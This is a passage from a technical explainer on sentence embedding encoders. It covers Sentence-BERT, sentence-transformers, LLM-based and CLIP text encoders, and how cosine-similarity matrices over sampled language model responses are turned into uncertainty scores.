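GloVe is a method from 2014 that gives every word one fixed vector, based on the words it tends to occur near. Averaging those vectors ignores context and word order, yet it beats averaged BERT by 6.5 points. InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder are sentence encoders from 2017 and 2018. (Gao and colleagues' slightly higher figure of 56.7 for plain BERT comes from averaging its first and last layers.)

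BERT's vectors do contain information about meaning, despite the low scores. Reimers and Gurevych trained a simple classifier on each kind of embedding for seven other tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Averaged BERT vectors reached a mean accuracy of 84.94% and CLS vectors 84.66%, compared with 81.52% for GloVe and 87.41% for base Sentence-BERT. Their explanation is that a classifier can learn to use some of the numbers in an embedding and ignore others, while cosine similarity treats them all equally.

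Sentence-BERT's training can also lose information. On one of the seven tasks, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, averaged BERT vectors scored 92.8% and base Sentence-BERT scored 89.6%.

The CLS vector can also work well as a sentence embedding after suitable training. Without further training, BERT's CLS vector scored only 16.50 on the test set of the STS benchmark. When Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT with CLS pooling, it scored 79.80 on the development set, one point below mean pooling.

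### Sentence-BERT's three objectives

Sentence-BERT runs two texts separately through the same network to get embeddings u and v. Reimers and Gurevych chose among three training objectives, depending on the available data.

For pairs with labels, they used a classifier:

o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

Here |u − v| is the absolute difference at each position. If u = (3, 1) and v = (2, 4), the difference is (1, 3), and the classifier receives the six numbers (3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 3). The matrix W turns them into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct label, using about a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One pass through the data was enough and took less than 20 minutes.

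After training, users discard the classifier and compare u and v by cosine similarity, although the formula doesn't include the cosine. The term |u − v| lets the classifier use the distance between the embeddings, so training tends to bring entailing sentences together and move other pairs apart. Without that term, the correlation on the STS benchmark's development set fell from 80.78 to 66.04. Using |u − v| alone gave 69.78.

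However, a Sentence-BERT model can learn to recognise contradictions during training without giving contradictory sentences a low cosine similarity. Suppose two contradictory sentences have the embeddings u = (5, 5, 5, 0.5) and v = (5, 5, 5, −0.5). The classifier can put a large weight on the difference in the last position and correctly label the pair a contradiction, even though their cosine similarity is 0.99.

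For pairs with a numerical rating, the objective is regression on the cosine:

loss = (cos(u, v) − y)²

where y is the human rating, rescaled from 0–5 to 0–1. A pair rated 4 has a target of 0.8, so a cosine of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.04. Unlike the contrastive loss, this objective gives the size of the cosine a meaning, since 0.8 should correspond to a rating of 4. But the rating is still a judgement of similarity, not of whether two responses give the same answer. The pooling method mattered much more here than with the classifier. Mean pooling scored 87.44 on the development part and max pooling 69.92.

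The triplet objective uses an anchor text a, a positive p and a negative n:

loss = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + ε, 0)

The letters now stand for the embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych set the margin ε to 1, so if the positive is at distance 2.0 from the anchor and the negative is at 2.5, the loss is 0.5. If the negative is at distance 3.0 or more, the loss is zero and training on this triplet doesn't change the three embeddings.

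They used this objective on about 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia, in which the anchor and the positive come from the same section of an article and the negative comes from another section. In one triplet, from an article about the broadcaster Alice Arnold, the anchor describes her joining a BBC drama company in 1988, the positive describes media attention in 2012, and the negative mentions golf as a hobby. The trained base model placed the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in 80.4% of test triplets. Because the anchor and the positive can report quite different facts, an encoder trained this way learns to group texts by theme.

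The version of Sentence-BERT that scored 74.89 was trained through the classifier, not with the contrastive loss, though people often describe Sentence-BERT as contrastively trained. The 2019 experiments used the triplet objective, which is related to the contrastive loss, only for the Wikipedia sections. The confusion probably arises because Sentence-BERT grew into a software library, Sentence Transformers, whose best-known models do use the contrastive loss.

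### The models that now go by the name

Two of these models are all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* documentation recommends the MPNet model for quality and describes the MiniLM model as five times faster. The library also gives access to more than 6,000 encoders that others have published.

The Hugging Face model cards for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* and *all-mpnet-base-v2* describe the same training, which used the contrastive loss with batches of 1,024 pairs. The first model starts from MiniLM, a small network with six layers, rather than from BERT. The second starts from MPNet, which is about the size of base BERT.

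| | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in an embedding | 384 | 768 |
| Training pairs available | 1.17 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Length limit in training | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Default limit in use | 256 word pieces | 384 word pieces |

Training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, using about 102 million pairs, under a tenth of those available. The full collection draws on 32 datasets. Reddit comments supply 62% of its pairs, and scientific papers linked by citation supply many more. The SNLI and MultiNLI data behind the original Sentence-BERT account for about one pair in 4,200. The shares used in training may differ because the developers gave each dataset its own sampling weight.

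Most of these pairs are texts that belong together but don't mean the same thing, such as a comment and a reply, a question and its answer, or a paper's title and its abstract. Only about 7% come from datasets of duplicate questions, captions of the same image, paraphrases and similar material. A high cosine similarity from these encoders is therefore stronger evidence that two texts are closely related than that they make the same claim.

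The collection also includes 73,346 pairs from TriviaQA, which Kuhn and colleagues used to test semantic entropy. This could give the encoders a slight advantage in uncertainty tests on TriviaQA, although the training matched questions with text that answers them and never compared several responses to the same question.

The length limits matter for long responses. By default, the MiniLM model drops everything after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words. If a language model explains its reasoning at length and gives its answer at the end, the embedding may not reflect the answer. Even a response that fits within the limit may be longer than any text the encoder was trained on.

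### What separate encoding loses

Reading two texts separately rather than together makes similarity scores less accurate, especially on topics the model wasn't trained on. The argument-similarity test mentioned earlier has 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When Reimers and Gurevych trained and tested on all three topics, the base Sentence-BERT encoder reached a Spearman correlation of 74.13, almost level with the BERT cross-encoder at 74.84. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, Sentence-BERT fell to 50.65 and the cross-encoder to 57.23.

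The Sentence-BERT paper suggests that the cross-encoder can still compare two arguments word by word when the topic is new, but that Sentence-BERT needs more than two training topics to learn which features of an argument matter in general. Both models still did better on the unseen topic than a method that weights shared words by their rarity, which scored 42.95.

The result on unseen topics is more relevant to comparing a language model's responses, because users can ask about anything. Training an encoder on a billion varied pairs should leave fewer topics unseen than training it on two debates, so the gap may now be smaller.

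### Plain BERT and sentence encoders on the output of language models

Karev and Xu (2025), in *ConSCompF*, tried several encoders on text written by language models to measure how similar the models are overall. Eleven models each answered 520 instructions five times. For each instruction, Karev and Xu averaged each model's five embeddings and computed the cosine between the averages of two models. They then combined the cosines from all instructions into one similarity score for each pair of models.

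In another experiment, they used 5,200 instructions to compare a small language model, TinyLlama, with compressed versions of itself and with a version told to talk like a pirate. They also reported a consistency score, the average cosine between pairs of responses to the same instruction. Grewal and colleagues propose the same quantity for estimating uncertainty. The table gives the standard deviation of each score.

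| Encoder | Similarity between language models | Consistency of TinyLlama versions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, CLS vector | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| BART, CLS vector | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| BERT, CLS vector | 0.0309 | 0.0087 |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 0.0309 | 0.0080 |
| MPNet-base-v2 | 0.0756 | 0.0198 |
| MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.0740 | 0.0215 |

The last two encoders are sentence-transformers models, and their scores vary more than twice as much as BERT's. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with a revised training procedure, gives almost the same score to every pair of texts it compares. Karev and Xu conclude that the wider spread makes comparisons more accurate, and they chose MiniLM.

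That conclusion doesn't follow from the spread alone. Moving every cosine halfway towards 1 would halve the standard deviation but wouldn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC would stay the same. Plain BERT's poor correlation with human ratings is stronger evidence against it, because that correlation depends on the order.

Karev and Xu wanted an encoder that is sensitive to writing style, because style helps distinguish one language model from another. But someone comparing several answers to a factual question wants a score that ignores style and changes only with the answer. The figures are also averages over hundreds or thousands of instructions, while an uncertainty method has to distinguish individual questions.

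### Encoders built on large language models

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) divides current multilingual encoders into two families. One builds on BERT, with networks that use context on both sides of each token from the start. The other adapts large language models that originally learned to predict the next token.

EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October 2026, shows how this adaptation works. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained Gemma 4 language model and let each token use the tokens after it as well as those before. They then added mean pooling and a final layer that produces a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. The text part has 271 million parameters (trained weights), and other parts handle images and sound.

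In the early stages of training, the model mostly learned to copy the embeddings of a larger Google encoder, a technique called distillation. In the last stage, Schechter Vera and colleagues replaced distillation with a contrastive loss that includes hard negatives. When they tested an intermediate version on images, video and documents, further distillation left the score almost unchanged at 52.28, while the contrastive stage raised it to 55.46.

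They also added two terms that address weaknesses of the basic contrastive loss. One is the average squared dot product between the embeddings of different texts in a batch:

spread = average of (qᵢ · qⱼ)², over all i ≠ j

Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0.8 add 0.64 to this average, while two with a cosine of 0.1 add 0.01, so training pushes the cosines of unrelated texts towards 0. The other term directly penalises unsuitable cosines for positive pairs and hard negatives. These extra terms make the actual values of the cosines matter, as well as the differences between them, which should make a fixed cutoff more dependable within this one encoder.

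Many newer encoders also accept an instruction in front of the text. EmbeddingGemma 2 has seven standard instructions, including one for search queries and one for sentence similarity, which goes in front of both texts. Other encoders accept instructions in any wording. One is Qwen3-Embedding, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. *ALEE* (2026), a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, gives it the instruction to "represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives". An older sentence-transformers model in the same test takes no instruction.

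Because similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison, instructions could in principle help. For example, a user could instruct the encoder to represent only the city that a response names. Whether this works depends on how well the encoder has learned to follow such specific requests. A general instruction such as "sentence similarity" doesn't identify the part of a response that answers the question.

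Scores from different encoders remain hard to compare. In one example from Sentence Transformers, Qwen3-Embedding compares a question about the Red Planet with three sentences. The sentence about Mars gets a cosine of 0.61, one about Jupiter 0.44 and one about photosynthesis 0.19. In another example, INSTRUCTOR, an older instruction-following encoder, compares a question about yams with three passages. The passage about yams gets 0.88, but one about American housing law gets 0.70. A cutoff of 0.65 would reject the sentence about Mars in the first example and accept the passage about housing law in the second.

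LaBSE, an encoder for 109 languages, is good at finding translations but, according to Sentence Transformers, less good at judging the similarity of sentences that aren't translations of each other. Encoders such as Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2 are instead trained on several kinds of task in many languages.

### Where they stand on the leaderboards

Researchers usually compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In 2025, *MMTEB* introduced a multilingual extension with more than 500 tasks in ten categories, covering over 250 languages. The categories include STS, search, clustering, classification and finding translations.

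*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) explains that the multilingual leaderboard ranks models by a Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each task. This ranking can differ from one based on average scores. If model A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 70, 61 and 61, A has the higher average (70 against 64), but B ranks first because it scores higher on two of the three tasks. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* also stresses that the order of the models depends on how the scores are combined.

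Encoders built on large language models held the top places on embedding leaderboards in 2026. Microsoft reported that its Harrier model ranked first on the multilingual benchmark as of April 6. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B was second and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b third, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that the Nvidia model ranked first in October 2025. Nvidia reported that another of its encoders, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, led RTEB, a separate leaderboard for search, in July 2026 with a score of 78.5.

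Larger models score higher, but the gains are modest for the extra size. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1-0.6b* page lists average scores of 66.5 for the version with 270 million parameters, 69.0 for 600 million and 74.3 for 27 billion. All three accept texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so they are much less likely to truncate a text than the MiniLM model is.

A high overall rank doesn't guarantee that an encoder is good at comparing answers. The table shows some of the English results Schechter Vera and colleagues collected for models under a billion parameters. Pair classification, which includes deciding whether two questions are duplicates, is probably the closest category to checking whether two responses agree.

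| Encoder | Overall average | Search | STS | Pair classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan-embedding-2.0-en | 71.7 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 82.0 |
| jina-embed-v5-text-nano | 71.1 | 58.8 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 70.5 | 61.8 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 68.5 | 51.7 | 83.2 | 86.4 |
| Nano-Em1-0.6B-v2.1 | 67.9 | 46.6 | 85.4 | 89.9 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 66.3 | 55.4 | 84.4 | 87.2 |

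Yuan has the highest overall average because it does so well at search, but it has the lowest pair classification score here. In that category, the mxbai model, a 2024 model with the same architecture as the large version of BERT, scores at least 2.5 points higher than three of the newer encoders that have higher overall averages. Sentence Transformers also caution that models with high leaderboard scores don't necessarily do well on a user's own task.

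STS seems to require less detail in an embedding than search does. Shortening EmbeddingGemma 2's embeddings to their first 128 numbers lowers the model's English STS score only from 83.2 to 82.5, but lowers its search score from 51.7 to 43.7.

How much sentence encoders have improved on STS since 2019 depends on which Sentence-BERT model they are compared with. On six of the seven datasets from the 2019 tests, EmbeddingGemma 2 averages 84.2, while the base Sentence-BERT trained only on entailment data averages 75.0. On the STS benchmark alone, EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 87.5. This is only 1.4 points above the large Sentence-BERT that Reimers and Gurevych also trained on that benchmark's own ratings, and below their best BERT cross-encoder.

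## What does CLIP's text encoder learn about the similarity of two texts?

OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, to match images with their captions. The training never compares one text with another. Two captions get similar embeddings only because they suit similar images, so the training does little to separate texts that differ in ways a picture wouldn't show. This matters for anyone who uses CLIP's text encoder to compare a language model's responses, as Ao and colleagues do.

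### How CLIP's training works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, such as common words and the titles of Wikipedia articles, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because many different texts can accompany the same image, so they switched to the easier task of matching each text to its image.

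Each batch had N = 32,768 pairs. If iₙ is the embedding of image n and tₙ the embedding of its text, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σₙ [ log ( exp(cos(iₙ, tₙ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(cos(iₙ, tₘ)/τ) ) + log ( exp(cos(iₙ, tₙ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(cos(iₘ, tₙ)/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for an image from all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for a text. The loss is symmetric because it gives the two directions equal weight. Training also adjusted the temperature τ, which started at 0.07 and could not fall below 0.01.

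Every cosine in the formula is between an image and a text. The loss uses all of the about 1.07 billion image-text cosines in a full batch, but none of the batch's about 537 million pairs of texts. *IsoCLIP* (2026) analyzes the loss and concludes that the only interaction within the image side is between an image and itself, which does nothing to bring similar images together. The formula treats texts the same way.

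Captions of different photos can still end up close together. Suppose two photos of dogs on beaches have the captions "A dog runs along the shore" and "A puppy plays on the beach". Each training step moves a caption towards its own photo and away from photos it could be confused with. If the image encoder gives the two photos similar embeddings, their captions end up near each other. Radford and colleagues saw the same effect with images when they used CLIP to look for duplicates. Photos of different soccer balls, or of different flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity because people would describe them in similar words.

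The loss can also push such captions apart. If both dog photos are in the same batch, the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other photo, even though it fits. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Contrastive Learning Meets Language-Image Pre-Training*, argue that this is common in web data. They trained two models on the same 35 million pairs, one with CLIP's loss and one that assigns images and texts to shared clusters and uses no negatives. The clustering model's average correlation with human ratings on seven STS datasets was 62.8, compared with 60.7 for CLIP.

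### The text encoder

CLIP's basic text encoder is a transformer with 12 layers and 63 million parameters, a little over half the size of base BERT. Radford and colleagues trained it from scratch, whereas SimCSE and Sentence-BERT start from a pretrained language model. They made the encoder wider in some larger versions of CLIP but never deeper, because enlarging the text encoder affected CLIP's results less than enlarging the image encoder.

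Each token's vector uses only the tokens before it, as in GPT-style models. The last position is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole text. CLIP places an end marker there and takes that marker's vector from the top layer. A final matrix, called a projection, converts it into an embedding that CLIP can compare with images. The embedding has 512 numbers in the versions named ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 and 768 in ViT-L/14. (The names describe the image encoder.)

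The CLIP paper gives the text encoder's maximum input length as 76 tokens, though later papers usually give 77. Either limit is less than a third of the MiniLM encoder's default of 256, and fits most captions but not a long response.

### Do images determine how similar two texts are?

Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that CLIP's loss only loosely constrains the similarity of two texts. Suppose an image has the embedding (1, 0) and two captions each have a cosine of 0.8 with it. Both captions could be at (0.8, 0.6), which would give them a cosine of 1 with each other. Or one could be at (0.8, 0.6) and the other at (0.8, −0.6), which would give them a cosine of 0.28 but match the image equally well. Mistretta and colleagues calculate that the distance between the captions can be at most twice their distance from the image, where distance is 1 minus the cosine.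 That would rule out any cosine below 0.6 here. The doubling rule holds for angles but not for this distance, so a single image constrains the captions' similarity even less than they calculate.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the argument works only because it uses a single reference point. If we add a second image at (0, 1), its cosine is 0.6 with the caption at (0.8, 0.6) and −0.6 with the caption at (0.8, −0.6), so the two arrangements no longer fit equally well. In general, if embeddings have d numbers, cosines with d reference points in independent directions determine an embedding completely. Herzog and Wang prove this for images with texts as the reference points, but the same algebra applies to texts with images as the reference points. With hundreds of millions of images and at most 1,024 numbers in an embedding,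 there are plenty of reference points.

Once two texts' similarities to images are fixed, their similarity to each other isn't arbitrary, but it may still miss differences that matter in an answer. Photos that accompany "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched in 1999" probably look much the same, so the loss does little to separate the two sentences. Sentences about London and Birmingham should be easier to separate, because the two cities look different and CLIP's image embeddings contain some information about place. When Radford and colleagues guessed where each test photo was taken by finding its nearest neighbour among a million others, 33% of the guesses were within 25 km. Dates can sometimes be visible too, because some images contain writing and CLIP learned to read some of it.

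*Mitigate the Gap* (2024) takes a position between these two. It argues that an image-text loss alone can't produce meaningful distances between texts, and proposes adding a loss that pushes different images apart. It adds no such loss for texts, because once the images are separated, the image-text loss separates the texts too.

Mistretta and colleagues also tested how well CLIP compares captions. They used datasets in which each photo has several captions, took one caption as a query, and ranked all the others by cosine similarity to it, aiming to put captions of the same photo at the top. They then repeated the test, replacing each query's text embedding with an image embedding. To get this, they searched for an artificial input to the image encoder whose embedding was close to the query's. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 37.7 to 40.6 for ViT-B/32 and from 38.2 to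 41.3 for ViT-L/14. They conclude that CLIP compares an image with a text better than it compares two texts.

Herzog and Wang offer another explanation for the same kind of gain in tests on images. Converting an image embedding into a text embedding may help because it discards details and keeps the main subject, which is what matters for the test score. They got a bigger gain without any conversion, by keeping only the directions in which the names of object categories vary most. Precision for ViT-B/32 rose from 41.6 to 49.0, compared with 42.9 for the conversion method. The simpler method helped about as much with SigLIP 2, which is trained to compare images with images, so the gain can't be a sign that such training was missing. Herzog and Wang didn't test captions, but the explanation could apply there too, because captions of one photo often mention different details of the same scene.

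### CLIP against BERT after further training

*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of encoder on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Four CLIP text encoders averaged between 71.1 and 73.6, while two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa averaged between 81.9 and 87.2. The table shows the scores for two encoders of similar size, with 110 million and 123 million parameters.

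| Task | BERT-base | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.8 | 30.6 |
| Is the film review positive? | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| How similar are two sentences (STS benchmark)? | 88.8 | 82.3 |
| Does one sentence entail another (MNLI)? | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.5 | 82.9 |
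| Does one text entail another (RTE)? | 65.3 | 52.7 |
| Average | 81.9 | 73.4 |

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they trained the encoders further on each task, but they almost certainly did. Their score of 88.8 for BERT on the STS benchmark is far above the 16.50 that Reimers and Gurevych got from BERT's CLS vector without further training.

The gap is widest for grammar. Predicting a missing word often requires knowing how the sentence is structured, whereas recognising "dog", "beach" and "running" is usually enough to match a caption with its photo. The gap is smallest for film reviews, where a few words such as "dull" or "brilliant" are often enough to tell whether the review is positive. CLIP's results on entailment are more worrying for comparing answers, because deciding whether two responses agree is a closely related task. On RTE, an entailment test with two possible labels,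 CLIP did about as well as guessing.

*On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models* (Zhao, Ono and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP's training captions contain roughly as much text as the 3.3 billion words BERT was trained on. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the kind of text and the training task, not the amount of text. BERT also benefits from using context on both sides of each token.

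### Same meaning or same picture?

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues separated similarity of meaning from similarity of scene. They used pairs of photo captions that people had rated from 0 to 5 for closeness of meaning, and labeled each pair by whether both captions came from the same photo. The ratings and labels don't always match. For example, "A man is flying a kite" and "Clouds over a green field" could describe one photo, though neither implies the other. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each encoder's cosine similarity with the human ratings and with the same-photo labels.

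| Encoder | Parameters | Human ratings of meaning | Same photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 67.6 | 39.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 67.5 | 39.3 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 70.0 | 42.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 70.2 | 43.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63 million | 66.6 | 44.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 123 million | 68.7 | 45.0 |

All the CLIP encoders, including the smallest, beat all the BERT-style encoders at recognising captions of the same photo. On the human ratings, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores about a point higher than BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and only the much larger models beat it. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP does worse on these ratings therefore doesn't hold for models of equal size.

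Chen and colleagues got these results by averaging each encoder's token vectors instead of using the embedding that CLIP's training compares with images. CLIP's average includes vectors for early tokens, which reflect only the beginning of the caption. The results therefore don't establish how well CLIP's usual output would do.

A lead on the same-photo test is both an advantage and a drawback for comparing responses, because two incompatible answers can fit nearly the same picture. For example, a photo of the bridge would suit both "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923."

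### Why CLIP can beat plain BERT on STS

Without further training, CLIP does much better than BERT on semantic textual similarity (STS). *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (Liu and Soatto, 2024) lists average correlations over seven STS datasets: 67.0 for CLIP ViT-L/14, 54.8 for the average of BERT's token vectors and 29.2 for BERT's CLS vector. Unsupervised SimCSE scores 76.3.

Without further training, the test measures how well the cosine between two texts' vectors already reflects meaning. CLIP has an advantage here because its training, unlike BERT's, uses the cosine between a single vector for the whole text and another vector, although the other vector comes from an image. The order reverses after further training on a task because an encoder can then use whatever information its vectors contain, and BERT's vectors contain more. SimCSE does well on both tests because its training also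 uses the cosine and its vectors are rich in information like BERT's.

Like other contrastive losses, CLIP's also discourages text embeddings from crowding together. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues, Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP's representations of words are more evenly spread than GPT-2's. The two models are similar in size and have nearly the same design, so the training task is the most likely cause of the difference.

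However, the final projection seems to remove information about the text. Zhou and colleagues report that the end marker's vector consistently does better on STS before the projection than after it. CLIP's training optimizes the projection to match text embeddings with image embeddings, which doesn't require keeping details that images lack.

CLIP's STS score may also overstate how well it compares texts in general, since some of the sentence pairs are image captions. Liu and Soatto tested how well texts can be compared using only the images they produce. They gave two texts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and measured how differently it altered the same noisy images for each text. This measure had an average STS correlation of 65.4, almost as high as CLIP's. The generator uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts, so the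 two results aren't independent. Liu and Soatto doubt that images can capture expressions such as "imaginary numbers" or "conscience".

They also tested the generator's text encoder on pairs of single words. Its correlation with human similarity ratings was 42.8 for nouns, 40.6 for adjectives and only 10.3 for verbs. One would expect this if the encoder learned mainly from still pictures, which show things and their qualities more clearly than actions. But the test included no encoder trained only on text, and verbs may be hard for such encoders too.

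### Can more captions make up for the missing comparison?

Training on more image-text pairs improves CLIP's STS scores, but slowly. The table combines results from three papers. OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP trained on public data.

| Model | Image-text pairs | STS average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained from scratch | 2.8 million | 55.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| CLIP, trained from scratch | 35 million | 60.7 | Zhou and colleagues |
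| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 65.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 67.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 69.6 | Kim and colleagues |

The models differ in other ways, so the trend is only approximate. OpenCLIP still performed well below SimCSE after training on 2 billion pairs.

The last three results come from Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024). They noticed that CLIP returned different images for "A newly married couple walking down a street" and "A recently wed couple strolling down a road". To fix this, they had language models rewrite 5 million web captions in plain language, then rewrite each result using different words. They trained CLIP's text encoder further on these texts and left the image encoder unchanged. By comparing different losses, they also identified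 which part of the training made the difference.

| Further training of OpenAI's CLIP | STS average | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 63.4 |
| Images with their original captions | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| Images with original captions and both paraphrases | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Images with second paraphrases, plus pairs of texts | 72.2 | 63.5 |
| Pairs of texts only | 74.5 | 56.7 |

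Half of the improvement from 65.1 to 72.2 came from training longer on images and captions. Using the paraphrases as extra captions added only 0.1 points. The paraphrases became useful for STS when the loss compared them directly with other texts. LaCLIP, which was trained from the start with paraphrases as extra captions, averaged 58.8 on STS, compared with 67.2 for the OpenCLIP model trained on the same 400 million pairs.

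Training only on pairs of texts gave the best STS score but lowered accuracy on images by almost seven points, because the text embeddings moved away from the images they had matched. This loss wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to compare responses, but they would have little reason to start with CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues added text comparisons during the original training instead. Their small CLIP model's STS score rose from 55.5 to 57.6 when they included SimCSE's unsupervised loss, and to 64.5 with the supervised version. Both losses spread the text embeddings more evenly and weakened their match with images.

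Comparing texts in the loss isn't enough if the target is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also trained CyCLIP, a variant of CLIP that includes the penalty

(cos(iⱼ, iₖ) − cos(tⱼ, tₖ))²

for each two pairs j and k in a batch. If two photos have a cosine of 0.9 and their captions 0.5, the penalty is 0.16, and training brings the two values closer together. CyCLIP was better than CLIP at matching images with texts, but its STS average was lower, at 53.7. The penalty asks the captions to be as similar as the photos, which is a different matter from being as similar as their meanings.

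Among newer models that handle images, SigLIP 2 (2025) adds comparisons between images to its training, which can only indirectly affect how it compares texts. EmbeddingGemma 2's training included text tasks. It averages 84.2 on six of the seven STS datasets, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scores no higher than 73.6 on any of the seven. An encoder can therefore work with images and still compare texts well, provided that its training includes text tasks.

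## How are similarity scores turned into an uncertainty estimate?

Suppose a language model answers the question about the UK's largest city four times. Responses A, B and C name London in different words, and response D names Birmingham. An encoder gives each pair of London responses a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each pair that includes D a similarity of 0.5. (These values are made up, and a real encoder might place Birmingham much closer to London.) The similarities form a matrix W, with 1s on the diagonal because every response is identical to itself.

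| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An uncertainty method reduces this matrix to one number. The methods below give this matrix scores from −3.89 to 1.39, so a score is useful only when compared with the same method's scores for other questions.

### Averaging the similarities

The simplest score, from Grewal and colleagues, is

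U = 1 − c̄

where c̄ is the average cosine over all pairs of different responses. Three pairs at 0.9 and three at 0.5 average 0.70, so the uncertainty is 0.30.

Lin and colleagues treat the responses as a graph. Each response is a node, and the similarity of two responses is the weight of the link between them. The degree of a response, dⱼ, is the sum of its row in W. Here A, B and C each have a degree of 3.3, and D has a degree of 2.5. For m responses, the degree score is

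U_Deg = (m² − Σⱼ dⱼ) / m²

The degrees add up to 12.4, so the score is (16 − 12.4)/16 = 0.225.

With cosines as weights, this is the first score on a different scale. The sum of the degrees consists of m ones from the diagonal and m(m − 1) other entries with an average of c̄. Therefore

U_Deg = [m² − m − m(m − 1)c̄] / m² = ((m − 1)/m) (1 − c̄)

With four responses, that is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. If every question has the same number of responses, the two scores rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC and AUARC. Any difference in an experiment must then come from something else, such as a different encoder. The rankings can differ if the number of responses varies, for example after duplicates are removed.

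*A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) describes another version of this idea, *predictive kernel entropy*, which is the negative average of a similarity function called a kernel. If the kernel is cosine similarity and the average covers pairs of different responses, the score is −0.70, and it again ranks questions in the same order.

The degrees also provide a score for each response. Lin and colleagues call dⱼ/m the confidence in response j, and use "uncertainty" only for the question as a whole. A user could choose which response to keep by comparing their confidence scores, which are 0.825 for each London response and 0.625 for the Birmingham one.

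Averaging loses information about how the responses divide. Suppose the four responses to a second question form two pairs, with a cosine of 0.9 within each pair and 0.6 between the pairs. The average is again 0.70, so the score is 0.30 both for a model that gives one answer three times out of four and for a model that splits evenly between two answers.

### A soft count of meanings

Counting the distinct meanings is an alternative to averaging, but Lin and colleagues point out that meanings don't always have sharp boundaries. In their example, the question asks which city Zeus was the patron god of, and the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. They therefore propose a count that can take fractional values. Let D be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The normalised graph Laplacian is

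L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

In other words, we divide each similarity by √(dᵢdⱼ) and subtract the result from the identity matrix. If L has the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ, the score is

U_EigV = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, this formula counts the distinct responses. If three responses are the same and the fourth is different, the graph has two unconnected parts. By a standard theorem, L has one zero eigenvalue for each unconnected part. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 2.

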